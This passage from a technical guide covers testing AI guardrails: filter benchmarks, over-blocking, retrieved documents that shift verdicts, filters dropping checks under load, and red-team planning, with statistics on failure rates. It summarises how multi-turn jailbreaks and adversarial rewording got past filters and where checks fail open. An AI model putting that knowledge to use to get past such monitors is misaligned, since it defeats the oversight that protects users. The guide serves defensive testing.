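| 0.50 | 50 | 1,990 | £3,740 | £5,730 | £41,550 |
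| 0.90 | 100 | 398 | £3,898 | £4,296 | £11,460 |
| 0.99 | 175 | 50 | £6,175 | £6,225 | £7,125 |

The cheapest setting is different in each column. The strictest filter is cheapest if a false block costs £1, and the most lenient is cheapest at £20, which might be the right figure if blocked customers take their business elsewhere. The retailer therefore needs a rough estimate of what a false block costs before it can say which setting is best. The calculation also assumes that every miss can be priced, which is doubtful if one of them exposes a customer's home address.

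Either a false block or a miss can be the worse error. For legal questions, Chen chose a formula that counts a false block as more than twice as bad as a miss, which would put the cut-off above two-thirds under the rule above. He picked his system's setting on a separate validation set, so the test examples did not influence the choice.

### Security, efficiency and utility

A team choosing a filter can start from published comparisons. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) organises the research on jailbreak filters and presents the broadest framework for them, which has three parts.

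The security measures are the pass rate, which is the share of attacks the filter lets through, and the attack success rate, which is the share that end in a harmful reply. The efficiency measures are the delay the filter adds and the extra GPU memory it needs. The utility measure is the false-block rate on harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails in 13 set-ups against nine kinds of attack, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the main model. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o, the LLM judge, gave the reply the top harm score. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 prompts that sound toxic but are not. The table below shows some of the results, averaged over the attacks. Its last column rescales the false-block rates on the toxic-sounding prompts so that the best of the 13 set-ups scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

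| Filter | What it reads | Attacks let through | Attacks that succeeded | False-block score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% | – |
| Perplexity Filter | message | 95.8% | 23.9% | 1.00 |
| Prompt Guard | message | 59.7% | 16.3% | 0.89 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | message | 42.5% | 16.0% | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | message | 35.2% | 14.3% | 0.46 |
| WildGuard | message and reply | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0.91 |
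| GuardReasoner | message | 28.0% | 13.5% | 0.56 |
| GuardReasoner | message and reply | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.91 |

A false-block rate means little without recall, because a filter that never blocks anything has no false blocks. Perplexity Filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request. It had the best false-block score, but it caught only 38% of one such attack and none of the other eight kinds of attack. SelfDefend had the opposite problem, wrongly blocking 22.1% of the toxic-sounding prompts.

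The two security columns differ because the main model often refuses an attack by itself. Prompt Guard let through all 315 attacks in Bengali, yet only 4.4% succeeded, the same share as with no filter. Someone who looked only at successful attacks could credit the filter for the model's refusals, then find that more attacks succeed than expected after switching to a more compliant model. For filters that check the reply, the columns match because the pass rate counts only harmful replies that the filter let through.

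Letting a filter read the reply as well as the user's message reduced false blocks, probably because a harmless answer helps show that a suspicious question was innocent. But a filter that reads the reply can't run until the main model finishes. Most set-ups added no more than half a second of delay, while GuardReasoner, which reasons before each verdict, was among the slowest and used the most memory.

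Wang and colleagues also averaged five measures into one ranking. Prompt Guard came first, even though it let through about 60% of attacks, because it is small and fast. A team with plenty of computing power and a lot to lose from a missed attack would rank the filters differently, and Wang and colleagues say the best choice depends on the deployment.

Averages over attacks can also hide an attack that works against most set-ups. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several messages and adapts as it goes, succeeded at least 85% of the time in 12 of the 13 set-ups, including both versions of GuardReasoner. These filters date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rankings are out of date, but a team can apply the same measures to current filters.

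### Poly-Guard

Poly-Guard, also called GuardSet-X, is a test set by Kang and colleagues that measures how well filters handle different policies. It has more than 100,000 examples in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on it. The table gives F1 and recall, in per cent, for five of them in four areas.

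| Guardrail | Messaging and posting platforms | Finance | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 / 81.6 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 80.2 / 74.3 | 63.8 / 54.6 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 / 85.1 | 86.5 / 77.1 | 76.4 / 63.8 | 55.0 / 50.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 / 54.8 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 56.6 / 65.8 | 39.0 / 29.0 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 39.1 / 27.9 | 64.1 / 53.0 | 46.0 / 33.1 | 44.3 / 37.4 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 / 12.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.1 |

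The set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so a useless filter that blocked everything would still have an F1 of 66.7%, from 100% recall and 50% precision. In code, the best of the 19 guardrails had an F1 of only 64.0%. In law, four scored above 66.7%, one of them by a tenth of a point.

The scores near zero probably reflect a mismatch between the services' policies and the test requests more than faulty software. Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation services mainly detect content such as hate and violence, and a polite request for help with insider trading contains neither. Kang and colleagues had also reworded the malicious finance requests to sound well-meaning. A retailer that bought a general moderation service to stop refund fraud could get equally poor results for the same reason.

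Filters in the social media domain averaged 70% precision but 48% recall, so they missed more than half of the violations. From the first LlamaGuard to the fourth, average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29% to 61%, but the score for hate speech fell slightly between the third and fourth versions. Bigger models did not always score higher. The retailer should therefore rerun its own tests before upgrading a filter, even to a version with a better overall score.

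Kang and colleagues then took examples that five of the strongest guardrails had all caught and added text designed to mislead the guardrails. Granite Guardian (5B) let through 93% of the altered examples on average, three others let through between 65% and 78%, and WildGuard let through 20%. Testing on the original examples alone would not have revealed Granite Guardian's weakness.

Most of the policies come from Western institutions, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Language models wrote the examples, and none of the eight domains is retail customer service.

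### Tests for over-blocking

Ordinary harmless prompts are a weak test of false blocks because few of them look suspicious. Specialised tests use acceptable messages that resemble unacceptable ones. XSTest, a well-known example, has 250 safe prompts, such as questions that use a violent word innocently, and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts prevent a filter from passing by allowing everything. According to Kang and colleagues, such sets test the right thing, but they depend on human annotation and usually contain only a few hundred examples. OR-Bench, the source of Wang and colleagues' toxic-sounding prompts, however, has 80,000 prompts.

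These tests can reveal differences between filters that otherwise perform similarly. *Exstill* (2026) compares its new guard model with others on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The new model flagged 9.8% of them, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, although the two scored within a point of each other at detecting harm. The comparison comes from the new model's developers, who have an interest in the result.

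When a filter has a very low false-block rate, testers should also check its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other filters, GradSafe and JBShield, blocked three and one. The paper attributes those low numbers to more permissive detection rules, not to better filtering overall. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports both false blocks and misses. On one test set, OpenGuardrails-Text had 1% false blocks and 32% misses, while SingGuard had 1% and 12%, which makes SingGuard clearly better on that set. The paper's own model had 2% and 5%, and whether that beats SingGuard depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *TRACE* (2026) found similarly wide differences among 18 guardrail models, some of which blocked large amounts of safe content.

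### Why a narrow application needs its own acceptable examples

Public tests cover innocent questions that people in general might ask, so they can fail to show that a filter handles questions from a particular company's customers poorly.

People who want to obey the law often have to name a crime to ask, for instance, whether posting radical slogans abroad would break a particular article of the criminal code. An untuned classifier with 322 million parameters wrongly blocked 85 of Chen's 238 legal questions of this kind (36%) and missed 57 of 369 real violations. A larger untuned model wrongly blocked 215 of the 238 questions. Its overall accuracy implies that it also caught 367 of the 369 violations, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test made up only of violations.

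Chen looked for the cause by keeping the sensitive terms fixed and changing the words around them. The smaller classifier's estimated probability of a violation stayed above 0.88 even when the wording made clear that the person was only asking. The retailer can run the same test with its own products. Its filters must let through messages such as "Which of your knives is best for cutting up a chicken?" and "The drain cleaner burned my hand, what should I do?"

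After the smaller classifier was trained on similar legal questions, its false blocks fell from 85 to 1 and its misses from 57 to 6. Chen, who developed the tuned system, notes that with 238 legitimate questions, a single mistake changes the false-block rate by 0.42 percentage points. His 95% confidence interval for the untuned classifier's rate is 30% to 42%, so the problem is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

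Uber had similar trouble with small models. Pal and colleagues tested five models on three sets of queries to one real assistant: the most frequent queries, a random sample and a more extensive set. The fastest model approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate queries, depending on the set. The model they chose approved 99% to 100%, but it let through 15% of a set of general attacks, compared with 11% for the fastest model. A test using only attacks would therefore have favored the fastest model.

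Examples of acceptable requests also help define what is outside the assistant's job. Pal and colleagues built a test set of 2,180 messages for four imaginary assistants, including a banking one and a travel one. Some of the hardest messages were ordinary requests sent to the wrong assistant, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel. With only a general description of the assistant's job, their filter caught 57% of out-of-scope messages. With a list of permitted requests, it caught 83%, and after they studied its mistakes and reworded the list, it caught 94%. The false-block rate stayed at about 4% throughout. A list of forbidden requests alone caught only 15%, because no list can cover everything outside an assistant's job. The messages were mostly synthetic and the filter is Uber's own product, but the comparison between the lists is still useful because the same model read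 the same messages each time.

Results from Mo and colleagues suggest that a filter's training examples matter as much as its test examples. They trained existing filters on some sources and tested them on others. The F1 score on unsafe content fell from about 90% to 66% for LlamaGuard 3 (8B), and from 91% to 37% for Qwen3Guard (8B). Some of the drop may come from a different mix of safe and unsafe messages, but the retailer shouldn't expect a score from someone else's data to carry over to its own.

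Tuning a filter on the company's own messages can make it less accurate on other kinds of messages. When Chen trained the smaller classifier only on legal questions, its accuracy on a general Chinese safety test fell from 60% to 57%, and on offensive language from 55% to 47%. Mixing 458 general examples into the training raised overall accuracy to 65% and kept false blocks on legal questions at one in 238. If the retailer tunes its fraud classifier on messages about kettles and parcels, it should rerun the old attack examples afterwards.

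## Testing the whole application

A customer asks the retailer's assistant for a £35 refund on a cracked kettle, and the application pays it. The reply confirms the payment and quotes a 16-digit order reference. An output filter that looks for card numbers matches the reference and blocks the reply, so the customer sees a standard refusal message. She assumes the refund failed and asks again, and the application pays another £35.

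A test of the filter alone would record one false block, which the retailer might price at £2 of an agent's time. Here the false block also cost £35, because it came after the refund had been paid and led to a second payment. Only a test that runs the whole application and then checks the refund ledger would reveal the second payment.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose the application has one input filter and one output filter, each with a 2% false-block rate, and a typical customer sends six messages. If errors are independent across the 12 checks, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. Real errors probably cluster, since a customer who asks about knives tends to mention them again, so the true share of conversations affected would be lower. To measure it, the retailer has to count conversations with at least one false block, as well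 as individual messages.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a pilot that matched 17 organisations' AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot found that connecting a model to existing data and systems adds places where the application can fail. Most teams wrote tests for their own use case and rarely used public test sets except to check the content safety of applications for outside users.

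### Complete conversations, with the tools connected

To test a complete conversation, the tester writes down what the shop's records contain at the start, what the customer wants and says, and what the records must show at the end. For example, a customer with two recent orders asks for a refund on a kettle, gives the wrong order number and then corrects it. Ordinary code can then check that the ledger shows one £35 refund to the original card and that the other order is unchanged. Checking only the reply is riskier, because "We have refunded £35" looks right even if no payment went out.

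These tests should run the refund function on a copy of the payment system that moves no real money. Otherwise, an assistant could pass every conversation test even if its configuration drops tool calls, as some NeMo Guardrails configurations do, and no customer could get a refund.

The tests should also cover what happens after a block. *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), from the software testing podcast and newsletter AI in Testing Daily, recommends putting three events into one multi-step test: a blocked message, an acceptable message whose reply gets blocked, and an unauthorised tool call. The tester can then see whether the chat window recovers and the customer can continue. If a filter reads the whole conversation, one blocked message left in the history might cause it to block everything that follows.

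Fixed scripts make runs easy to compare, but if the assistant asks an unexpected question, the next scripted line may no longer make sense. A language model playing the customer can answer the question, but its replies may vary between runs and stray from the customer's original goal. The retailer could use scripts to compare versions and simulated customers to look for new problems.

Long conversations need separate tests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Both this classifier and language models doing the same job got worse at detection as the preceding text got longer. Only 29 conversations reached 128,000 tokens, and the long ones also differed in content,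 so length may not be the cause. The retailer could test the effect of length by putting the same fraudulent request in the second message of one conversation and the twentieth of another.

The same study shows why the timing of a block matters. At one setting, the classifier flagged 94% of 2,828 harmful conversations at some point. But in 795 of the 2,828 (28%), the first flag came after the first harmful passage. A late flag could still stop most of a long set of harmful instructions, but it would not help the retailer if the application had already paid a refund.

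### Switching filters on and off

The retailer can find out what each filter contributes by repeating the tests with different filters switched on. The messages, model version, settings and starting records should stay the same, and each test should run several times. The table gives invented results for an assistant with two filters.

| Filters switched on | Successful attacks out of 200 | Honest tasks completed out of 200 |
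|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output checker | 6 | 176 |
| Output checker only | 8 | 188 |
| Input classifier only | 9 | 182 |
| Neither | 40 | 194 |

Switching off only the classifier lets through two more attacks, and switching off only the checker lets through three more, because each filter catches most of what the other would have caught. With both off, 40 attacks succeed. The retailer could perhaps remove one filter, but removing both because switching off either one made little difference would be a serious mistake.

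The last column affects which filter to remove. Without the classifier, honest customers complete 12 more tasks out of 200. If we treat each of the retailer's daily messages as one task, that is about 6,000 more completed tasks a day, with roughly one more successful attack. The difference of two attacks in 200 could also be chance. Six of the honest customers' tasks fail even with no filters, so the filters don't cause every failure.

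Testing every combination of filters soon becomes impractical, because *n* filters have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten filters would need 1,024 rounds. The team can instead test with all filters on, with none, with each one off in turn, and with each one alone, which takes 22 rounds for ten filters. It can then add rounds for any pairs of filters that seem to overlap.

Extra checks can make the remaining answers look better by removing useful ones. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six layers for making a model's output more reliable. Voting between several answers and asking the model to correct itself did not recover accuracy, and only withheld doubtful records. Those layers were designed to catch mistakes rather than abuse, but a guardrail test can be misleading in the same way if it doesn't measure how many customers got the help they wanted.

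### NVIDIA's measurement of stacked guardrails

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives results for adding filters one at a time to a chatbot that answered questions from a company's documents. The chatbot's main model was Llama 3.1 70B. NVIDIA tested it on 215 interactions put together in-house, about 10% of which had more than one turn.

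| Guardrails | Violations detected | Average response time | 95% of responses arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content moderation | 83.0% | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| + jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| + topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

The 75% in the first row is the detection rate for the model and its written instructions, without filters. All three layers together raised detection to nearly 99% and added 0.53 seconds to the average response time, including 0.38 seconds from the first layer. The 95th-percentile response time rose by 0.69 seconds.

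The topic filter made the biggest difference. It cut undetected violations by about 90%, from 10.9% to 1.1%, whereas each earlier layer had removed about a third of what remained. Many of the test messages were probably off-topic requests, which the first two layers are not designed to catch. An application that receives few such requests would benefit less. NVIDIA added the topic filter last and did not test it alone, so the results don't show how much content moderation still contributes once the topic filter is on.

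A language model judged whether each response matched the expected behaviour, and people labelled the more complex interactions. NVIDIA recommends running such a judge several times on the same data and manually checking any cases where the results differ. None of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 215, so they must be percentages of a different total, perhaps the number of individual policy checks.

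NVIDIA makes the framework and all three filters, so it has an interest in a good result, and it also chose the test messages. It reports no false-block rate, and filters that refused half of all legitimate questions could have produced the same detection figures. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, argues on a page produced in partnership with NVIDIA that a good guardrail benchmark must measure misses, false blocks, latency and cost together. By that standard, NVIDIA's test shows that the layers caught more violations on its own examples with a modest delay, but not whether the improvement was worth the delay and any false blocks.

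### Why multiplying miss rates is misleading

Suppose the retailer has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of attacks will get past both. That is correct only if the filters' misses are independent. The general rule is

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks could together miss anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. If 6% of attacks get past both, the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first. Six of the retailer's 100 daily attacks would then succeed, instead of the one expected if the filters missed attacks independently.

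For two filters with miss rates *a* and *b*, and a correlation ρ between their misses,

share that both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

With both rates at 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ. The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Even a correlation of 0.2 would give 2.8%, almost three times the 1% for independent filters.

Different filters are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Two classifiers may have learned from the same public examples, or a message may hide its purpose so well that any filter would struggle. The multi-turn attack that defeated nearly all of Wang and colleagues' set-ups is a sign of this.

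To measure the overlap, the retailer should run both filters on every attack in the test set. Of 200 attacks, both filters might catch 172, each might miss eight that the other catches, and both might miss 12. Production logs won't provide these counts if the application stops at the first block, because the second filter doesn't run on attacks the first one blocks.

False blocks combine differently from missed attacks, because one filter's mistake is enough to block an honest customer. Two filters that each wrongly block 2% of ordinary messages will together block between 2% and 4% of them, or 1,998 to 3,996 out of 99,900 a day. In the worst case, the two filters miss the same attacks but block different honest customers, so the second filter adds almost no protection while doubling the false blocks.

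A second layer is most useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. A trust boundary that limits refunds to the price of the order doesn't read the message, so wording that gets past both filters doesn't change the limit.

### When retrieved documents are present

Many test sets contain only bare questions, but an assistant that searches documents combines the question with several passages of text. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, examined whether that extra text changes a guardrail's verdict. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

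A study by She and colleagues tested five language models as guardrails: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 from Meta, and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss. The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets and retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each one. Each guardrail then judged the question alone and the question with the passages. The passages were harmless, so the correct verdict stayed the same. To test output filtering, the researchers generated 54,179 replies with eight models. The guardrails judged each reply twice, once with only the question and once with the question and its passages.

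| | Checking questions | Checking replies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 that people checked |

Most changes made the verdict worse. For harmful questions, the average miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, more than any other guardrail, but on replies it changed its verdict less often than the other Llama Guards. A filter that works well on incoming messages may therefore not work well on outgoing ones.

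A single passage caused most of the changes in verdicts, and going from one passage to ten added few, which suggests that long documents were not the main cause. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though usually fewer than relevant ones did. Switching to another search method reduced the number of changes but left many.

She and colleagues then tried 1,569 harmless questions, chosen because they sound harmful. Adding the passages changed about 14% of the guardrails' verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Overall, the passages reduced false blocks on harmless questions and increased misses on harmful ones. One explanation is that calm encyclopaedic text makes the guardrail rate everything around it as safer. If so, adding documents works roughly like raising the cut-off, and a retailer that chose its cut-off using messages without documents would have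 to choose it again.

Two simple remedies helped only a little. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies. The smaller one often used up its output limit while reasoning, and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore the retrieved documents reduced changes for all five on replies, but for only three on questions. With these instructions, a larger share of the changes on questions were for the worse in four of the five guardrails.

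The study covers five guardrails, two search methods and one collection of documents, Wikipedia articles, which are unlike a retailer's returns policy. People also checked only small samples of the changed verdicts on replies. The exact percentages may not carry over, but the experiment is easy to repeat. The retailer can run its guardrail on each test message with and without the retailer's own documents. The retailer should also run each message without the documents twice, to see how many verdicts change when the input stays the same.

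Before doing so, the retailer should find out what text each filter receives. In the process described at the start, the input filters check the customer's message before any document search, so the passages can't affect them. An output filter may receive the whole prompt, including the documents. The passages in this experiment were all harmless, so documents that contain planted instructions need a separate test, which IMDA lists in its output tests as indirect prompt injection.

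### When a check doesn't run

The tests so far assume that the filters run every time, but a request can bypass them, or a filter can time out, crash or fall behind.

Some parts of an application may call the model without going through the guardrail. The retailer might run a nightly job that summarises complaints and drafts emails to customers. If a developer connected that job directly to the model, no filter would check the emails. AI in Testing Daily recommends denying direct access to the model and then running a test to prove that nothing can reach it except through the guardrail. The retailer can also compare the number of model calls on its supplier's bill with the number in the guardrail log. If the supplier charged for 104,000 calls and the log contains 100,000, the retailer needs to trace the other 4,000.

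A developer has to decide whether the application fails open (lets the message through) or fails closed (blocks it) when a filter gives no answer. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that offers both options for checks that run while a model is generating text. The developer can set a timeout and a circuit breaker, which stops calling a check after repeated failures. Checks can also run alongside the model without delaying it, but then the developer has to decide what happens when the queue of waiting checks is full.

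The best choice can depend on the request. The retailer might let the assistant answer questions about opening hours without its abuse filter for ten minutes, but block all refunds until the fraud filter is back. Testers should cause the failure on purpose by slowing the filter down, then making it return an error, then switching it off in the middle of a conversation. They should check what the customer sees, whether any unchecked text or payment gets out, and whether the log records the fault. They should also check what happens when the filter comes back. If the application repeats requests that were waiting, it could pay the same refund twice.

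AI in Testing Daily also recommends a trial in shadow mode, like Uber's. This can't replace the outage tests, because the application doesn't act on the guardrail's verdicts in shadow mode, and the trial therefore can't show how it handles a missing verdict.

**Partly streamed answers.** Most chat products show a reply while the model is still writing it. If the output filter needs the whole reply, either the customer waits or the text appears before the filter has checked it. A common compromise is to check the reply in pieces. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens a second, and the filter checks every 50 tokens and takes 0.4 seconds. If the application shows text immediately, a customer could see 50 + 100 × 0.4 = 90 unchecked tokens before the reply stops, enough for a name and address. If it holds each piece until the check is complete, the customer sees only checked text, but the first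 words arrive 0.9 seconds late.

Some newer filters score text as the model generates it. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one that runs inside SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models, with versions for 29 open models. Testers should still place forbidden text at the start, middle and end of replies, and split it across two pieces of streamed output. If the application withdraws a reply partway through, they should also check that the part already shown disappears from the screen and the conversation history.

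A filter that works in a quiet test can fail when many people use the application at once. In one load test of SGLang with 64 simultaneous users, the server's standard memory clean-up caused it to drop 18.38% of safety checks. After a change to protect the memory involved, the system produced 59.95 million output tokens over six hours without missing a check. *Where Live AI Apps Break* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) reports these figures and cites a post about Project Iris by the SGLang team and the AI company Reflection AI. LMSYS, an open research group, published the post on 30 November 2026.

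The effect of losing that many checks depends on how the application fails. Suppose the retailer's only filter normally misses 10% of attacks. If the application fails open, the miss rate becomes 18.38% + 81.62% × 10%, or about 26.5%. If it fails closed, it refuses at least 18.38% of ordinary messages while the load lasts. Neither problem would appear in a test that sends one message at a time.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI ran a separate load test on SGLang with up to 64 users, and every completed request that needed a safety score received one. Different memory settings may explain why this test lost no checks. The system held text back until its score arrived. When the classifier shared hardware with the main model, output fell by 4.8% at 64 users, and the median wait for the first text rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the classifier its own processor cut the drop in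 output to 0.6%. The figures for completed requests exclude two requests that ran past the deadline. A retailer should count unfinished requests separately, since the filter may have held them up.

The retailer could plausibly have 64 simultaneous users in a very busy hour. The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the time each request takes. The retailer's 100,000 messages a day come to about 1.2 a second, so if each takes 3.5 seconds, only about four are in progress at once. In an hour ten times busier, perhaps after a product recall, that number would rise to about 40. If the load then slowed each request to 5.5 seconds, it would reach 64. Customers who get no answer also resend their messages, which adds to the load.

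Besides setting the number of users for the load test, the retailer should use conversations of realistic length and the same memory settings as the live system, and run the test for several hours. Alfano and colleagues' runs lasted 20 minutes each, which might be too short to reveal a fault that builds up slowly. Some of the messages should be known attacks, so that the team can see whether the miss rate rises with traffic.

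### Making a red-team result meaningful

The tests above cover problems that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming is meant to find the others, and testers who adapt to what they see generally find more failures than fixed attack sets do. But a report that the red team found nothing is hard to interpret without knowing whether one intern spent an afternoon on it or ten specialists spent a month. The retailer should therefore write down the test conditions, including who will test and for how long, before the testing starts.

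The first condition is what the testers know. A tester with only the chat window is in the position of an ordinary scammer. One who has also read the filter list and the model's instructions is closer to a former employee, or to a scammer who has had months to experiment. Testers who know more usually find more problems in the same time, so a clean result from them is stronger evidence.

Testers also learn from the application's reactions. Alfano and colleagues replayed 15,507 recorded attacks on Reflection AI's model Beam, of which 1,282 had originally succeeded. If every attack that their classifier flagged by the end of the reply counts as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27% to 0.56%. This result covers only recorded attacks, made without seeing the classifier's reactions. A live attacker who could see which attempts failed might do better.

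An attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts. Suppose testers pursue 20 goals, such as getting a refund on someone else's order, and try each one ten times. If they succeed once on each of five goals, the success rate is 2.5% per attempt but 25% per goal. The per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating losses from casual fraud, and the per-goal rate for judging what a persistent scammer could achieve. A report that gives only the per-attempt rate makes the application look safer than it is.

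The plan should allow complete conversations and set their maximum length, because a ten-message conversation tests the application differently from ten single messages. It should also define success by the outcome, so that a refund to the wrong person counts as a failure even if the assistant apologises politely.

A stopping rule prevents the team from ending the exercise at a convenient moment. If testers stop at the first failure, the retailer learns about only one problem, and if they stop after the first day without a failure, the result depends mostly on luck. It is better to agree on a number of conversations beforehand and complete them all, unless something puts real people or their data at risk.

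After fixing a failure, the team should repeat the conversation that caused it several times, because it may not have failed every time even before the fix. Testers who know about the fix should then try other ways to reach the same goal, since the fix may catch only the original wording. The team should also rerun the acceptable conversations to check whether the fix blocks honest customers. It should report every round of testing, because a clean round after four failed ones is weaker evidence than a clean first round.

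#### A health assistant

The stakes are higher for a public health assistant like the one from Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency. The plan below is an invented example for such an assistant, not Synapxe's own plan.

| Condition | Plan |
|---|---|
| Goals | Ten, such as getting the assistant to reveal another patient's appointment, recommend an unsafe dose, or tell someone with chest pain to wait |
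| Testers | Doctors, security specialists, and speakers of each language that the assistant supports |
| Knowledge | Half of the conversations by testers who see only the chat window, half by testers who have also read the policy, instructions and filter list |
| Attempts | 30 conversations for each goal, 300 in total, with up to ten messages each |
| Grading | Two doctors grade medical answers separately and a third settles disagreements; access logs show whether the assistant opened another patient's record |
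| Stopping rule | Complete all 300, but pause at once if real patient data appears |
| Retest | Repeat each failed conversation 20 times, then hold 30 new ones for that goal, then rerun the acceptable questions |

The testers include doctors because many dangerous answers look harmless. A security specialist might not notice that a dose safe for an adult is unsafe for a child. Testers who speak other languages could find filters that work well only in English, a problem that Prompt Guard's failure on Bengali attacks suggests.

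The acceptable questions need particular care because wrongly blocking one can lead to someone being hurt. For example, if a father writes that his daughter has swallowed a whole packet of painkillers, a self-harm filter might block the message and show him a stock refusal. The retest should include messages like his, and the application should respond by immediately telling him to call an ambulance.

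Suppose testers cause nine failures in the 300 conversations, a rate of 3%. If all nine involve the same two goals, the assistant resisted every attempt at the other eight but has a serious weakness on those two, which can't be seen from the overall rate. Suppose also that eight of the nine failures came from testers who had read the filter list. Their failure rate was 8 in 150 (5.3%), compared with 1 in 150 (0.7%) for the other testers. The agency could find the lower rate somewhat reassuring only if it expected the filter list to stay secret.

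## How much testing supports a safety claim

Suppose the health agency fixes both weaknesses, and its testers then hold 300 new conversations without causing a failure. The assistant may still fail occasionally, because 300 conversations can easily miss a rare failure. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after these tests depends mostly on how many the agency ran and how similar they were to one another.

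### What a clean test shows

Suppose an application fails any one test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next. The application passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1%, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, so the agency would find no failures about three times in four.

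The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test, meaning one with no failures. The bound is the failure rate p at which a clean test of n conversations would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

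This means if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no failures. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the agency had reason to believe before testing.

The bound rises quickly with each failure.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | In 300 tests | In 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
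| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 3.5% | 0.35% |

Typical test sets therefore support only modest claims. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) reports that most testers in Singapore's pilot used a few hundred test cases. If a system passes 50 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%; with 200 prompts, it is 1.5%. Fifty is the upper end of IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic. At 100 attacks a day, a 1.5% failure rate would mean the retailer gives three refunds every two days.

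Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test without a failure supports a lower failure rate over a higher one. A system with a 1% failure rate would get through 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests) without a failure 0.5% of the time. A system with a 0.5% failure rate would do so 7.4% of the time, so the result favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so the result favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Of the eight public test sets in Kaur's audit, seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%.

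Showing that a new version has a lower failure rate than the old one takes more tests than putting a bound on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that the retailer would need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

### The Starter Kit's 10,000 prompts

According to a footnote in the Starter Kit, detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. That figure is too low by a factor of about nine. At a 0.01% failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99.99% chance requires ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 92,100 prompts.

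| True failure rate | Tests for a 63% chance of seeing a failure | For 95% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,099 |

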